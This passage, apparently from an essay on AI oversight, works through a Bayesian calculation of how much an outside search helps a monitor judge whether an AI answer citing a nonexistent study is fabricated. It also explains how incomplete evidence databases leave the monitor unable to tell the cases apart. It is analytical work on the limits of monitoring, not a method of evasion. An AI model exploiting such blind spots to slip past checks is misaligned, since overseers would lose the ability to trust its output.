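Outside evidence is the only one of the three that can differ between Dr. Yamamoto's two worlds at the moment the monitor needs a verdict. How much it helps depends on its reliability. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, works this out for a simple case with two possible hidden states. Let w be the probability that the text alone gives to the wrong state, and let g be the probability that an outside source identifies the state correctly. After the source has pointed to the right state, the probability of the wrong one is

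(1 − g) × w / [(1 − g) × w + g × (1 − w)]

Suppose a fluent answer makes a monitor 90% sure that a nonexistent study by Dr. Yamamoto is real. If a search that is right 80% of the time finds no such study, the monitor should still be 69% sure. If the search is right 95% of the time, this falls to 32%. The search result reverses the monitor's verdict only if the search's reliability (g) is greater than the monitor's initial confidence (w), and it removes all doubt only if g is 1. The calculation assumes that the monitor knows how reliable the search is.

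Even a reliable source can show only whether an answer has support, not whether it is true. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that no internal signal can certify truth in the worst case, but that a monitor can, under certain conditions, check an answer against approved evidence. That evidence may be incomplete. If the database leaves out the journal that published Dr. Yamamoto's study, the search finds nothing in either world, and the monitor again cannot tell the two worlds apart.
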